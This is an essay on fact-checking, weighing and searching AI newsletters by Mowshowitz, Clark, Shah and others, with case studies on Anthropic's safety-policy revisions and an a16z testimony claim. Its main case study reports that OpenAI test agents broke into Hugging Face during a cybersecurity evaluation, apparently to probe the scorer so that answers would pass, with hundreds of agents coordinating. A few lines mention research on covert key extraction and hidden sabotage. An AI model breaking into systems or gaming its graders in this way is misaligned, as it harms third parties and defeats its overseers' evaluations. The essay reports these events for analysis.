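The explanation for the break-in changed more than any other part of the story. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Willison wrote early on that the model broke into Hugging Face to cheat by stealing the answers. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also wrote that the system had gone looking for the answers there.

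Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This matters for safety research because a model that studies the scorer may be learning how to make wrong answers pass, whereas stealing an answer key is a shortcut to the right ones. Anyone who cites a July newsletter as evidence that the agents cheated by stealing answers is probably citing the wrong behaviour.

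The later explanation is less certain than the dates. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, far more than any commentator had in July. But they had to infer motive from this material, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their report can't be used to correct early accounts of episodes during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's handling of the aftermath, because they did not cover those subjects.

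### Where the corrections appeared

Writers passed on the new facts in several ways, few of which would be visible to someone who read only the first report. Willison added an update dated 5 August to his original post. Two days later he published *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology drawn from the video of the Black Hat talk. It includes a detail absent from OpenAI's first statement, that the company discovered its own responsibility when it asked for certain credentials to be cancelled and found that they were already invalid.

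The Center for AI Safety followed up on its early report in the next issue of its AI Safety Newsletter, number 79. It reminded readers that the previous issue had covered break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, then reported what had come to light since, including the communication between OpenAI's agents. This helps anyone who starts with the later issue and reads backwards, but not someone who finds the earlier issue through a search and stops there.

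A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes Mowshowitz as writing that everything in the attack had happened "far too fast for a human-driven response" and that Hugging Face could only hope to keep pace by using AI of its own. This goes further than Hugging Face's disclosure, which said that AI had helped it detect the intrusion and analyse the attacker's log in hours instead of days. Hugging Face also said it had since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the problem was a delay in alerting staff, and that a faster human response could have helped.

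He also narrowed his claim that the AI "knew" nobody wanted it to do what it did. When the interviewer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* pressed him on the word, he instead called this an "unknown known", roughly something the model could have told you if you had asked. According to the podcast's notes, he was less surprised that the AI had broken out than that nobody had looked at the test environment for a week. Someone who read only his posts could miss both the narrower claim and the reason for it.

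Reactions to the investigators' 91-page report began within hours of its publication, and his was among the first. Platformer quotes him as saying that people would have dismissed the same events as too obvious in a work of fiction. The quote is good evidence of how the report struck an informed reader, but the report itself is the only source needed for its findings.

### A checking procedure

These steps take a few minutes for a minor item and perhaps an hour for an event like the attack.

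1. **Note the date and the version.** Write down when the issue came out and whether the text comes from the email, the main website or a crosspost. Then work out which facts were public that day. For an item on the attack, a date before 21 July rules out any confirmed attribution to OpenAI.

2. **Open the primary source.** Start with the document the author was using, which shows whether the item was a fair account at the time. Then find the most recent account from someone with direct access to the evidence. If the two disagree, check whether they are counting the same thing, as with models and agents.

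3. **Compare the quotation.** Look at the words around it as well. Fortune's quotation from Hugging Face was accurate, but the verb in front of it turned the date of detection into the date of the attack.

4. **Look for later issues on the same event.** Two or three weeks are usually enough for a story that Mowshowitz postponed, but an incident under investigation needs longer. New facts about the attack came out 5, 20 and 41 days after the first disclosure, so a search that stopped after three weeks would have missed the count of 700 agents. Six weeks would just have been enough. Even then the subject wasn't finished, since Mowshowitz's early October issue has a section called "Hugging the Face" about data that OpenAI's models had taken from various websites.

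5. **Record what changed.** Keep the old claim next to the new one, with a source and date for each, and say whether the old one was incomplete, wrong or a count of something else. "Model unknown" was incomplete, "one agent" was wrong, and "two models" counted something else. Replacing the old claim would destroy the information about when people learned better.

The six-week figure comes from a single case in which the company gave outsiders access. If a company publishes nothing more, the first report may remain the best one available, and it should then be labeled unconfirmed in the record.

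### What an uncorrected report is still good for

An early report that nobody corrected is still evidence of what its author believed that week, and reading it that way helps avoid judging the author unfairly in hindsight. Toner argued on 28 July that AI developers had long expected an incident of this kind. She wrote four weeks before the investigators described how hundreds of agents had worked together, so we can't infer from her not mentioning it whether she thought it important. Anyone writing a history of the reaction needs to know which account of the attack each person was reacting to.

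However, the belief has to be attributed to the right people. One of the investigators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their work began a week before the Black Hat talk, so it started around 29 July. From then on, a few outsiders had access to evidence that newsletter authors lacked. A newsletter issue from those days shows what someone could believe from the public evidence, and several issues by different authors give a better idea of how widely people believed it.

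The emailed version of Mowshowitz's newsletter is better than the web version for checking an early report, because it is a better record of what he thought when he sent it. He advises readers to prefer the web version, which includes corrections and is the better source for what happened.

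## Allowing for the author's position

An item can be accurate and still mislead, because an author's views, job and interests affect which events get into an issue, how much space each one gets and how the author judges it. Readers can allow for judgements most easily, because they can open the primary source and disagree. They can at least see how much space each story gets. Omissions are harder to allow for, because an issue doesn't show what its author left out. Finding a gap requires another publication, and explaining it requires some knowledge of the author's employer, beliefs and promises to sources.

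### Clark and Anthropic

Clark discloses on the newsletter's "about" page that he co-founded Anthropic, so readers know he is writing about his own company's field and competitors. On the same page he calls Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI, where he used to work, "an AI deployment company". Both companies do research and sell access to their models, so by describing them differently he makes a small judgement where most readers expect a plain fact. He is more neutral on his personal site, where he calls Anthropic "an AI research company".

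In February 2026 Clark listed his job on that site as Head of Policy. Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026), a minor source, described him at the end of March as newly named Head of Public Benefit. Either way, he is a senior official of a company that governments are deciding how to regulate, and anyone who cites Import AI on policy should note which job he held when the issue came out. He may also be writing about bodies he has advised. He sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024 and has joined working groups at organisations including the OECD.

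Clark's opinions are harder to identify than his employer. In *Import AI 410*, he wrote that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world, but he was describing other people. His own motto for the newsletter is "Things will be weird. Be not afraid." The blogger jacobbrooke95 (2026), who read fifty issues in a week, noticed the same calm in an item on automated cyberattacks, where Clark reported "without editorial alarm" that the best run had completed 22 of the 32 steps to a full break-in.

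That is one reader's impression, and Clark does sometimes imagine rogue AI systems in his comments. But someone searching the archive later could easily misread a calm tone. Sorting items by how worried the author sounded would probably rank some of Clark's most serious items too low.

### Mowshowitz's views, money and sources

Mowshowitz openly argues that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control of its future. In *AI #196* he thanks the people who are giving humanity a chance to survive. One heading in that issue is for people who are worried about AI killing everyone, and the next is for "other people" who are less worried. By ordering and wording the headings this way, he treats worry as the normal view.

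He bolds the headings he considers unusually important. *AI #196* has six of these, and one is a demand that Anthropic stop retiring its old models. The bold type helps readers who don't share his priorities, because they can easily see his ranking and ignore it.

In the same issue he writes that people now trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. He doesn't name the causes there, so the passage doesn't show whether an organisation in the week's news has received money on his advice. When an item praises a small non-profit, it is worth checking who funds it.

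Zvi Mowshowitz also works as a consultant, charging $1,000 an hour, or $500 for non-commercial projects he thinks are clearly worthwhile. People can hire him to write a post, which he says he can usually do in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so a post would cost $3,000 or $1,500. He promises not to take jobs that do more harm than good. He doesn't explain on his "about" page how he labels commissioned posts, but that isn't evidence that he has published one without a label.

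His rules on confidentiality matter more for interpreting a gap in the record. Most journalists expect a source to ask for confidentiality before speaking, but Mowshowitz lets sources ask afterwards. If an engineer tells him on Monday that a model is late and asks him on Wednesday to keep it quiet, he will leave it out of Thursday's issue. He will even tell sources that they probably should have asked for confidentiality. However, he won't remove anything he has already published.

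He also tries to prevent readers from working out secrets from what he does not write about. If he succeeds, readers cannot tell from his silence on a subject whether he knew about it. He has signed non-disclosure agreements, but all of them allow him to reveal that they exist. He tries to stop mentioning people if they ask him to, unless they are too closely involved in events, so a count of how often each researcher appears in his posts would miss anyone who had opted out.

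These rules presumably get him information that stricter journalists don't hear, but they also mean that some of what he reports has no source that anyone else can check.

Mowshowitz also avoids "heavily political topics", but he states that exception when listing the subjects he covers besides AI, and he still writes about the politics of AI. He led *AI #157* (late February 2026) with the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic and called the threats a danger to the republic.

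### Shah on selection and opinion

Shah has been franker about selection than either man. He admitted in 2021 that he chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he told readers not to treat the Alignment Newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. Even someone who deferred to him completely would go wrong, he wrote, because he often misjudged how important a piece of work was by his own standards. When a paper left him unimpressed, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it.

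He gave another reason that applies to any newsletter with a particular audience. He picked what other alignment researchers would benefit from hearing about, which can differ from what is good for the world. Steady progress on a known problem, such as how to train models from human feedback, might be very valuable but not worth telling those researchers about. A historian who measured the importance of each line of research by counting his summaries would underestimate this kind of work.

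In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah wrote that he still thought opinions were "probably the key feature" of the newsletter. He argued that many papers aim more to look impressive than to convey facts. Even honest authors choose their topic because they think it is important, so they tend to be too positive about it. A researcher who had no part in the work can give a less involved reader a better idea of how much it matters. A newsletter of neutral summaries would pass on authors' enthusiasm without correcting for it.

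By this argument, an opinion is least useful when its author is close to the work. Shah saw this problem with the posts he had written himself, because nobody gave readers a fresh view of them, and he knew of no easy solution. Clark has the same problem when he covers Anthropic. His judgement of an independent academic paper is the sort of outside opinion Shah had in mind, but his judgement of an Anthropic paper is closer to the authors' own. His judgement of papers from OpenAI or Google DeepMind is harder to classify, because he had no part in them and knows the field well, but also has a reason to want Anthropic's competitors to look worse.

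Shah mainly worried that his influence could cause an information cascade, in which many people hold a belief because one widely read source stated it, then become too confident because everyone around them believes it too. He took this possibility seriously because nearly everyone in the field read his newsletter, but he decided that the danger was small. He reasoned that each issue contained so much that some readers would forget any particular idea, so only big ideas that he repeated often could cause a cascade. His best example was his opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which still seemed common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also thought that established researchers wouldn't adopt a whole way of thinking just because others had, though they might give it too much weight.

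Shah had one example and no measurements, and he said that readers hardly ever responded. Apart from a colleague he talked to often, someone commented on the content about once every three or four weeks. His reasons also apply less well to Mowshowitz. Most single claims probably do get lost among the thirty or so headings in each issue, but the danger from AI is the sort of big idea that Shah meant, and Mowshowitz returns to it every week. Many of Mowshowitz's readers are also not researchers with settled views.

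Several people who expressed the same opinion in the same month may all have got it from one post. Their agreement shows that the opinion was popular but adds little evidence that it was right.

### Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's change to its main safety policy on 24 February 2026 shows all three effects. The Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Under the old version, Anthropic set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that promise.

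The old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another company was about to reach a dangerous level without proper ones, but Anthropic would have to admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, it plans to hold back on its own only if it has a significant lead. Anthropic also replaced most of the fixed requirements with a duty to make a strong argument that its models are safe, and promised a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

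The first accounts of version 3.0 already differed in tone, though all are compatible with the same document. Anthropic (2026) presented it as an update that would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update yet. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, from the news site Semafor, emphasised a loss of safety in its headline and quoted an executive's defence that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

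Transformer published an article before the end of February, within four days of the change, making it the fastest of the three newsletters on this story. The title, *The end of voluntary pauses*, is already a judgement, since it presents one company's decision as the end of a whole approach to safety. Such coverage is typical of a publication that follows policy and the AI companies.

Mowshowitz took much longer. *AI #157* came out two days after the change, but he didn't mention the policy in its introduction or in his list of planned posts. He called that week the first stressful one of the year and gave the Pentagon dispute as the main cause. His first full post on the policy appeared on 1 April, 36 days after the change, so a search limited to two or three weeks would have missed it. The delay is not a measure of how much he cared, because he then wrote two long posts in three days.

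The earlier of these, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is subtitled "A Matter of Trust" and is about whether Anthropic broke its word. He concluded that it had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He also thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it, and wrote that hardly anyone wanted it to keep the old promise merely for consistency.

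In a second *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post on 3 April, Mowshowitz set the broken promise aside and assessed the new text as if it were the company's first. He approved of some parts, including a new category for sabotage by AI systems inside a company and stronger protection against insiders who might steal a model. His main complaint was that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough. He also thought the planned safeguards ignored the central danger of automated AI research, which is that AI systems might improve themselves too quickly for anyone to stay in control.

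His position affects that last judgement most. A reader who thinks rapid self-improvement unlikely could accept everything he reports about the policy and still find it adequate. Several of his statements need different kinds of checking:

| Mowshowitz's statement | What it depends on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations have gone from the list of dangers Anthropic checks for | The text of the policy | Compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 |
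| Anthropic's board approved the changes only "very recently" | A confirmation from a source he doesn't name | Outsiders can't |
| People relied on the old promise | Accounts of private conversations, and public comments by staff | Read the comments in full, with the replies |
| The new policy lacks a "security mindset" | How hard he thinks alignment is | Compare someone who disagrees with him about that |

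His analysis also went out of date quickly. Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April, between his two posts, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The posts are good evidence of how he judged version 3.0, but they are a poor guide to the rules that applied later in the year.

### The apparent silence in Import AI

Clark seems not to have covered the change. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the Import AI front page, dates issue 449 to 16 March 2026. At one issue a week, issues 447 to 452 ran from about 2 March to about 6 April, or from just after the announcement to just after Mowshowitz's posts. The titles of those six issues name 18 subjects, including a satellite running AI, a Chinese model for electronic warfare and a robot drummer, but not Anthropic's policy. Clark's titles leave out some of his items, so he could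 have mentioned the change briefly, but he didn't treat it as a main subject in any of those weeks.

Readers will naturally suspect that he avoided an embarrassing story about his own company. He might also have kept quiet simply because, as a senior official, he would have seemed to be speaking for Anthropic if he discussed the change in his newsletter, whatever he intended.

The newsletter's focus on research could explain the silence just as well. *Import AI 447* describes Import AI as "a newsletter about AI research" and starts with a paper by academics on an economy in which machines do most of the work and people check the results. Clark does write about pauses when there is a paper to explain. *Import AI 421* covered a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress, and warned readers about the position of the institute,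 whose leaders were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Months after the policy change, *Import AI 467* included "pacing AI progress" in its title.

But the research focus isn't strict. Clark has reproduced a public statement by employees of AI companies, which, like a safety policy, isn't a research paper. Anthropic also published a 104-page report on the risks of its models along with version 3.0, and explaining long technical documents is what he does best.

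Clark's treatment of competitors would be a better test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also revise their safety frameworks, so someone could list the dates of those revisions and check the next three or four issues of Import AI after each one. The format would be the likelier explanation if Clark ignored those revisions too, and his job would be the likelier one if he covered them but skipped Anthropic's. Without that comparison, a researcher should record that the titles of issues 447 to 452 don't mention the change, and leave the reason open.

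### Objections from readers

Readers often challenge Mowshowitz in public, and some of the best challenges appear under the copies of his posts that he publishes on other sites. In his post on trust, he quoted Yudkowsky's claim that events had proved him right to call Anthropic's policy empty. Under Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a commenter asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty in advance. The commenter had searched with help from AI tools and found arguments that such policies were insufficient, which is a weaker claim than that they were empty.

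Someone replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made such predictions in front of more than thirty people at an event in 2024. The commenter accepted that those people had reason to trust his foresight more, but pointed out that everyone else had only a report of a conversation two years earlier. By the end the two largely agreed. Anyone who took the claim of successful prediction from the newsletter would not have known that no written version had turned up.

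The same commenter cited Mowshowitz as someone with better evidence of a successful prediction. His post linked to a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, where he had bet that they wouldn't. He also promised in the post to publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt its own interests.

A reader on Substack objected that people concerned about AI safety were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for never taking safety seriously. Mowshowitz had partly answered this in the post by arguing that being better than a careless competitor is no comfort, because "reality does not grade on a curve". The objection still matters for anyone counting his criticisms, because a company that publishes detailed promises gives its critics more to compare with its conduct. The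 number of complaints about Anthropic is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is.

Mowshowitz also gives space to the people he criticises. He quotes several Anthropic employees in the post, including Drake Thomas, who gets several long paragraphs. Thomas defends the new policy and thinks one of the quotations used against his colleagues was out of context. But he admits that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. A reader who distrusts Mowshowitz's verdict can find much of the case against it in the post.

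A comment on *AI #157* shows a smaller problem with where Mowshowitz puts his caveats. In the introduction, he reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 14.5 hours on METR's scale, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A reader complained that people were making too much of a noisy figure, then added that Mowshowitz had called it noisy later in the issue. His introductions give a useful quick overview, but a number taken from one needs checking against the full item.

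Only paying subscribers can comment on Import AI, which is one reason to expect fewer public objections to Clark. After Clark said that AI's effect on jobs was hard to predict, Mowshowitz objected in *AI #157* that Clark was assuming that predictions must come from past trends, and that AI would therefore affect work much as earlier technologies had. He added that Clark's chief executive was predicting "a country of geniuses in a data center". If Mowshowitz read him correctly, Clark was more cautious than his company's public position. One remark isn't enough to show how independent Clark usually is, but it is evidence against treating everything he writes as Anthropic's view.

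### A newsletter with different expectations

Many of these objections come from people who already think AI could be extremely dangerous. The commenters on LessWrong argued over who had predicted the broken promise and whether Anthropic's criteria had always been too vague, but hardly any asked whether a pause had been a sensible aim. Readers who want that question discussed have to turn to writers who start from other assumptions.

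The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor write AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter named after their April 2025 essay. Its article titles fairly summarize their position. In July 2024 they argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are "too unreliable to inform policy", and in May 2025 they argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. An earlier essay compares building a model that nobody can misuse with building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

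On these views, Anthropic's old policy was poorly founded, because it relied on model capability thresholds to decide when to stop. Dropping the promise would then look more like abandoning a poor method than losing an important protection. Mowshowitz's strongest reason for alarm, that AI systems might soon improve themselves, would also be less convincing. The argument that Anthropic broke its word would still hold, since it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

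The writers also choose different evidence on the same question. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay that used two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. A few months later, Clark took a single researcher's success in training a language model with AI help as a sign that AI was speeding up research. Both samples are small, and the two claims don't strictly conflict, because an AI system can speed up a person's work without being able to do all of it. But someone who read only Clark's newsletter would get a very different idea of what AI could do in research from someone who read only Narayanan and Kapoor's.

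Narayanan and Kapoor, too, have a stake in the idea their newsletter is named after, because they are expanding the 2025 essay into a book and lead a team that studies how to evaluate AI agents. They also publish too rarely to fill gaps in a weekly record. Their selection of their most important essays includes ten from the first eight months of 2026, most of them about a general question or a piece of research. The newsletter is useful for testing Mowshowitz's or Clark's judgement of an event, but not for finding out whether either of them missed one.

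## Finding an item again

Each issue has its own title, date and web address, so it is easy to find for anyone who knows its number or date. But readers more often remember a claim and forget where they saw it, and the claim may take up only two sentences in the middle of a section about something else. Mowshowitz's numbered series has nearly 200 issues with about 25 headings each, which leaves roughly 5,000 sections to search.

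### What titles and headings leave out

Mowshowitz titles each issue with a number and a short phrase, which often names a single story. He called *AI #58* "Stargate AGI" after a plan for a giant data center, a story listed only fourteenth in the contents. Other titles are jokes, such as "Oops" for *AI #52*, which helps readers find the issue only if they already know what went wrong that week.

The headings are more descriptive, but a recurring one such as "The Quest for Sane Regulations" only helps a reader find the right part of an issue once they have the right issue. Mowshowitz also puts news about AI law under other headings. In *AI #91* the next heading is "The Quest for Insane Regulations", and he discusses how strict China's rules are under a third, "Pick Up the Phone". In *AI #123* he covers a 99-1 vote on a regulatory moratorium under the usual heading and a set of proposals from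 the House of Representatives under "The Committee Recommends".

Some items appear under unexpected headings. In *AI #48*, Mowshowitz passes on Clark's observations about how the Chinese language model DeepSeek responds to subjects the Chinese Communist Party would rather not discuss. He puts them under "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", his heading for ways models fail to be useful in everyday life. Someone looking for an item on censorship would probably try China or regulation first.

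Coverage of a single event can also span several posts. In January 2024 Mowshowitz covered a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in a separate post, then added late reactions in the weekly issue. On 22 February he posted "The Gemini Incident", about Google's model, within an hour of *AI #52*. He has also split a week's issue in two, as with *AI #132 Part 2*. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he publishes five or more long posts a week, so searching three weeks can mean opening fifteen posts or more.

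Clark's titles are more informative because they usually list three topics. The title of issue 482 covers Huawei chips, drone detection and a science benchmark, but not the fourth item, on a startup called Noeri that wants many specialised models to replace a few dominant ones. Clark also tends to describe a story in the title without naming anyone. The "subterfuge during development" in the title of issue 481 refers to Scale AI's experiment with hidden harmful tasks, so a search for "Scale AI" has to cover the full text to find it.

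### Searching each archive

Clark files his issues on his own site under "Uncategorized", WordPress's default category, so readers can't use the category to filter them by topic or year. But the category page shows several issues in full, so a reader can search a few weeks at once with the browser's search function.

Clark gives the exact title of the paper or announcement in his closing link, so that title is the best search term for finding an older item if the reader knows it. He also refers to his earlier issues by number, so a reader who finds the newest item on a subject can sometimes follow these references back through the older ones. In the item on Scale AI, for example, he refers to issue 465 for research from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that AI systems could covertly extract access keys while doing ordinary programming.

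Mowshowitz's Substack site has an archive page with titles, dates and a search box. His posts also appear on WordPress and LessWrong, so a search that misses one copy may find another. The contents list of *AI #64* has the same wording on LessWrong as on Substack, so the same search terms should work on either site.

LessWrong is also easier to browse by date, because GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading it, lists everything posted on a given day. Its list for 22 February 2024 starts with Heicklen's *Contra Ngo et al* (2024), followed by AI #52. Each entry shows the author, time, score, number of comments and estimated reading time, which was 29 minutes for AI #52 and 18 for the Gemini post. The list is a quick way to find the separate posts that Mowshowitz published around the same time as a weekly issue.

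A site-restricted search covers all of an author's posts at once. The reader types "site:" and the blog's domain into a search engine, followed by the words to look for. Search engines don't promise to index every page, or all of a very long one, so a reader can first test the search on something known to be there. For example, AI #46 has an item about a job at San Francisco's Misalignment Museum. If searching Mowshowitz's site for "misalignment museum" doesn't bring up that issue, an empty result for another item from the same period is little evidence that the item isn't there. The same test works for Substack's search box.

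### Contents lists and section links

Mowshowitz opens each weekly issue with a contents list that gives every heading and a remark of a few words. It takes a minute to read, and is the fastest way to check an issue that may take half an hour to read in full. But the remark usually covers only one item in the section. In the regulation section of *AI #46*, he discusses:

- the investment firm a16z's testimony to the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament
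- a US request that would let countries exempt companies from an AI treaty
- a report on building security features into AI chips
- China's first officially approved training data
- talks in Geneva between North American AI companies and Chinese experts
- a proposal for $10 million to start a US AI safety institute

His remark on the contents list mentions only the House of Lords. Someone looking for the Geneva talks could read the whole list and conclude the issue didn't cover them.

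A section link is a web address that opens an issue at a particular heading. Substack creates one for each heading, and readers can copy it from there. The link works only in the Substack version of the issue. If Mowshowitz later rewords the heading, the link will probably still open the issue, but at the top.

Giving someone a heading to search for is cruder, but it works in any copy, including the email. Leaving off the end of the heading helps because Mowshowitz varies the wording. The contents lists of *AI #64* and *AI #27* have "The Quest for Sane Regulation", while those of *AI #58* and *AI #123* use the plural "Regulations". A page search for "sane regulation" finds both forms, as well as "Insane Regulations".

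### Mowshowitz's own search tool

Mowshowitz, like his readers, has trouble finding items in his archive. In November 2025 he wrote that he uses Zvi Archivist, a custom chatbot built on ChatGPT, to check whether he has already covered something, when he did so and what he said. He chose the titles and headings himself and still needs a chatbot, so an outsider can't expect to find items from those alone.

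He didn't say how often Zvi Archivist misses something, or whether anyone else can use it. A reader could build a similar tool from saved copies of the issues. The safest way to use one is to ask for an issue number and an exact sentence, then look for that sentence in that issue, because a chatbot can invent a convincing match. If the chatbot answers that Mowshowitz never covered a subject, that answer is harder to check and deserves less trust.

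### Tracing the a16z claim

One well-known item shows how these aids work together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024), Scott Alexander reported a claim that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had told the House of Lords that AI interpretability was now "resolved". Interpretability is research into how AI models arrive at their outputs. Alexander wrote that no AI researcher would support that statement, and that the firm therefore either didn't understand the basics of a field it invests in or was committing perjury.

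He gave this as entry 13 of 55, linked to Mowshowitz's discussion, and told readers to press Ctrl+F and search for "The Quest For Sane Regulations". The search helps because the link opens AI #46 at the top, the right entry comes after 15 others on the contents list, and the issue's title, "Meet the New Year", doesn't indicate the topic.

The contents list doesn't mention a16z or interpretability. Its only clue is the remark "It seems you can just lie to the House of Lords". A reader who remembered only that somebody had lied about AI might try the section "Liar Liar", which is about research into making language models more honest.

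Alexander's search term happens to lead straight to the right section, because it uses the plural. Mowshowitz wrote the singular "Regulation" in the contents list and the plural in the section heading, so the search skips the list. In that section he quotes the testimony's claim that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem, and he calls this a deliberate fraud. Alexander's links post had left open the possibility that the firm was merely ignorant, so a reader who stopped there would not know that Mowshowitz had ruled it out.

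The last step is to find the original. a16z submitted it as written evidence to an inquiry into large language models by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024), and Parliament publishes such evidence on its committee website. Searching the document for "black box" or "resolved this issue" would find the disputed sentence. Searching for "interpretability" could easily fail, because the sentence doesn't contain that word. Searching for "secured", which Mowshowitz puts in quotation marks while mocking the passage, also fails, because a16z wrote "ensuring the integrity".

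A site that prepares documents for AI search has only part of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*. The excerpt includes passages on academic research and competition with China but not the disputed sentence, so a reader who found only this copy might wrongly conclude that Alexander and Mowshowitz made up the quotation.

### Where a reader without the link would fail

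Dates are a bigger problem here than words. The committee asked for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Its report came out on 2 February 2024, the date on UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024). Alexander's post followed on 29 February, according to *A16Z*, a page in a machine-built index of his blog.

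Even the issue in between takes some work to date. It is numbered 46 in its title but 47 in its web address. Counting back one week per issue from AI #52, on 22 February, gives 11 January for number 46 and 18 January for number 47. Mowshowitz dated a correction in the text 17 January, so the 18th is impossible and the 11th is probably right. The count is approximate because he doesn't always publish exactly a week apart. For example, LessWrong dates AI #51 just two days before AI #52.

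| Document | Date | Words that find the claim |
|---|---|---|
| a16z's written evidence | By the end of September 2023, if it met the deadline | "black box", "resolved this issue" |
| Mowshowitz's AI #46 | About 11 January 2024 | "House of Lords", "a16z" |
| The committee's report | 2 February 2024 | None needed; it identifies the inquiry |
| Alexander's links post | 29 February 2024 | "a16z", "interpretability" |

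A reader who checked the three weeks after the deadline for evidence would stop in October, well over two months before the issue came out. Searching forward from the committee's report would miss it too, because the issue came out about three weeks before the report. Alexander's post came about seven weeks after the issue, so its date doesn't help much either. Without the link, the best chance is to search Mowshowitz's whole archive for "a16z" and "House of Lords" together.

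No official page records when people noticed the testimony, which is the date that matters. The incomplete copy is dated 8 January, without a year. If the year is 2024, someone was already passing the document around a few days before Mowshowitz wrote about it. That is weak evidence, but it is more useful than any of the official dates.

Mowshowitz originally wrote that he wanted someone thrown in prison for the testimony. After a viral tweet highlighted the sentence, he withdrew it but quoted it in a note explaining why. A reader who remembers only the tweet can therefore still find the right issue by searching for the quoted words.

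### A search procedure

For most items, these steps take less time than reading a single issue.

1. Find the date of the event in a primary source. For a document that attracted no attention at first, also look for the date when people began to discuss it. Social media posts and news reports are usually enough for that.

2. Open the issues and separate posts from the next two or three weeks. In the introduction to *AI #41*, for example, Mowshowitz mentions two separate posts, including one on the safety policies of AI companies.

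3. Read each contents list for the subject and for anything that could be a joke about it. Then search the page even if the list looks unpromising, because the item may be the fifth in a section whose remark covers only the first.

4. Search for names before concepts. Writers may call the same problem interpretability, transparency or the black box, but they have fewer ways to refer to a firm or a committee. Allow for abbreviations and spelling mistakes. The incomplete copy of the testimony has "Andreesen" in its title, with one "s" missing, and a page search for "Andrees" finds both spellings.

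5. If one name brings up too much, add a second. Mowshowitz has criticised a16z repeatedly. In AI #132 Part 2 he attacks its case against regulation and calls one common argument a "zombie lie", so "a16z" and "lie" could easily lead to the wrong issue. "House of Lords" is much less likely to.

6. If nothing turns up, repeat the search in another copy and extend it by several weeks in both directions. Then try a different newsletter, whose author may link to the missing item as Alexander did.

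A search can miss an event the author covered if he postponed the story or moved it to a separate post. The item may also contain no searchable words, as when an author pastes in a tweet or chart as an image. Entry 50 in Alexander's links post has no text after its number, presumably because it is a picture.

The value of an empty result depends on how the reader searched. If the reader opened every post from the right weeks and searched each one for two or three names, finding nothing is fairly good evidence that the author didn't discuss the event then, while one failed query in a search engine is hardly any evidence. A useful note of the result lists the issues, the copies and the search terms, as in "no mention of a16z or the House of Lords in AI #50 to #52, Substack copies". Another researcher could then see that the search didn't cover January.

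## Building an index of what the newsletters reported

An index is a list that readers can search or sort by fixed fields such as date, subject and source. Neither Clark nor Mowshowitz seems to publish one, which is partly why it takes so many steps to trace a single claim about a16z. Rohin Shah published one for the Alignment Newsletter, and his experience is the best evidence of how much work an index takes and how long people will keep maintaining it.

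### Shah's spreadsheet

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah told readers to think of him as someone who "maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and incidentally emails out a list of the changes every week. This description was roughly accurate, since he had a private version of the spreadsheet before the first public issue and wrote a script that generated each email from the spreadsheet.

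Daniel O'Connell later wrote a program to load the newsletter's entries into a larger dataset of alignment research. *add loader script* lists the fields under the dataset's own names, which may differ from Shah's column titles. Each entry has a title, authors, a date and a web address. Other fields record the venue, category, issue number, summarizer, opinion, prerequisites and further reading, and whether Shah marked the piece as a highlight. Shah also used the categories to divide the newsletter into sections, such as "Other progress in AI".

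The separate field for opinions is the most useful part of this design for a newsletter with a strong point of view, because it keeps readers from mistaking Shah's judgement for a paper's findings. The field for the summariser came later, when the researcher Richard Ngo began to contribute and readers needed to know who wrote each summary. Shah's script also stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if it named an unknown summariser. Such checks take almost no effort once written, and an index of news could have a similar one for any report dated earlier than the event it describes.

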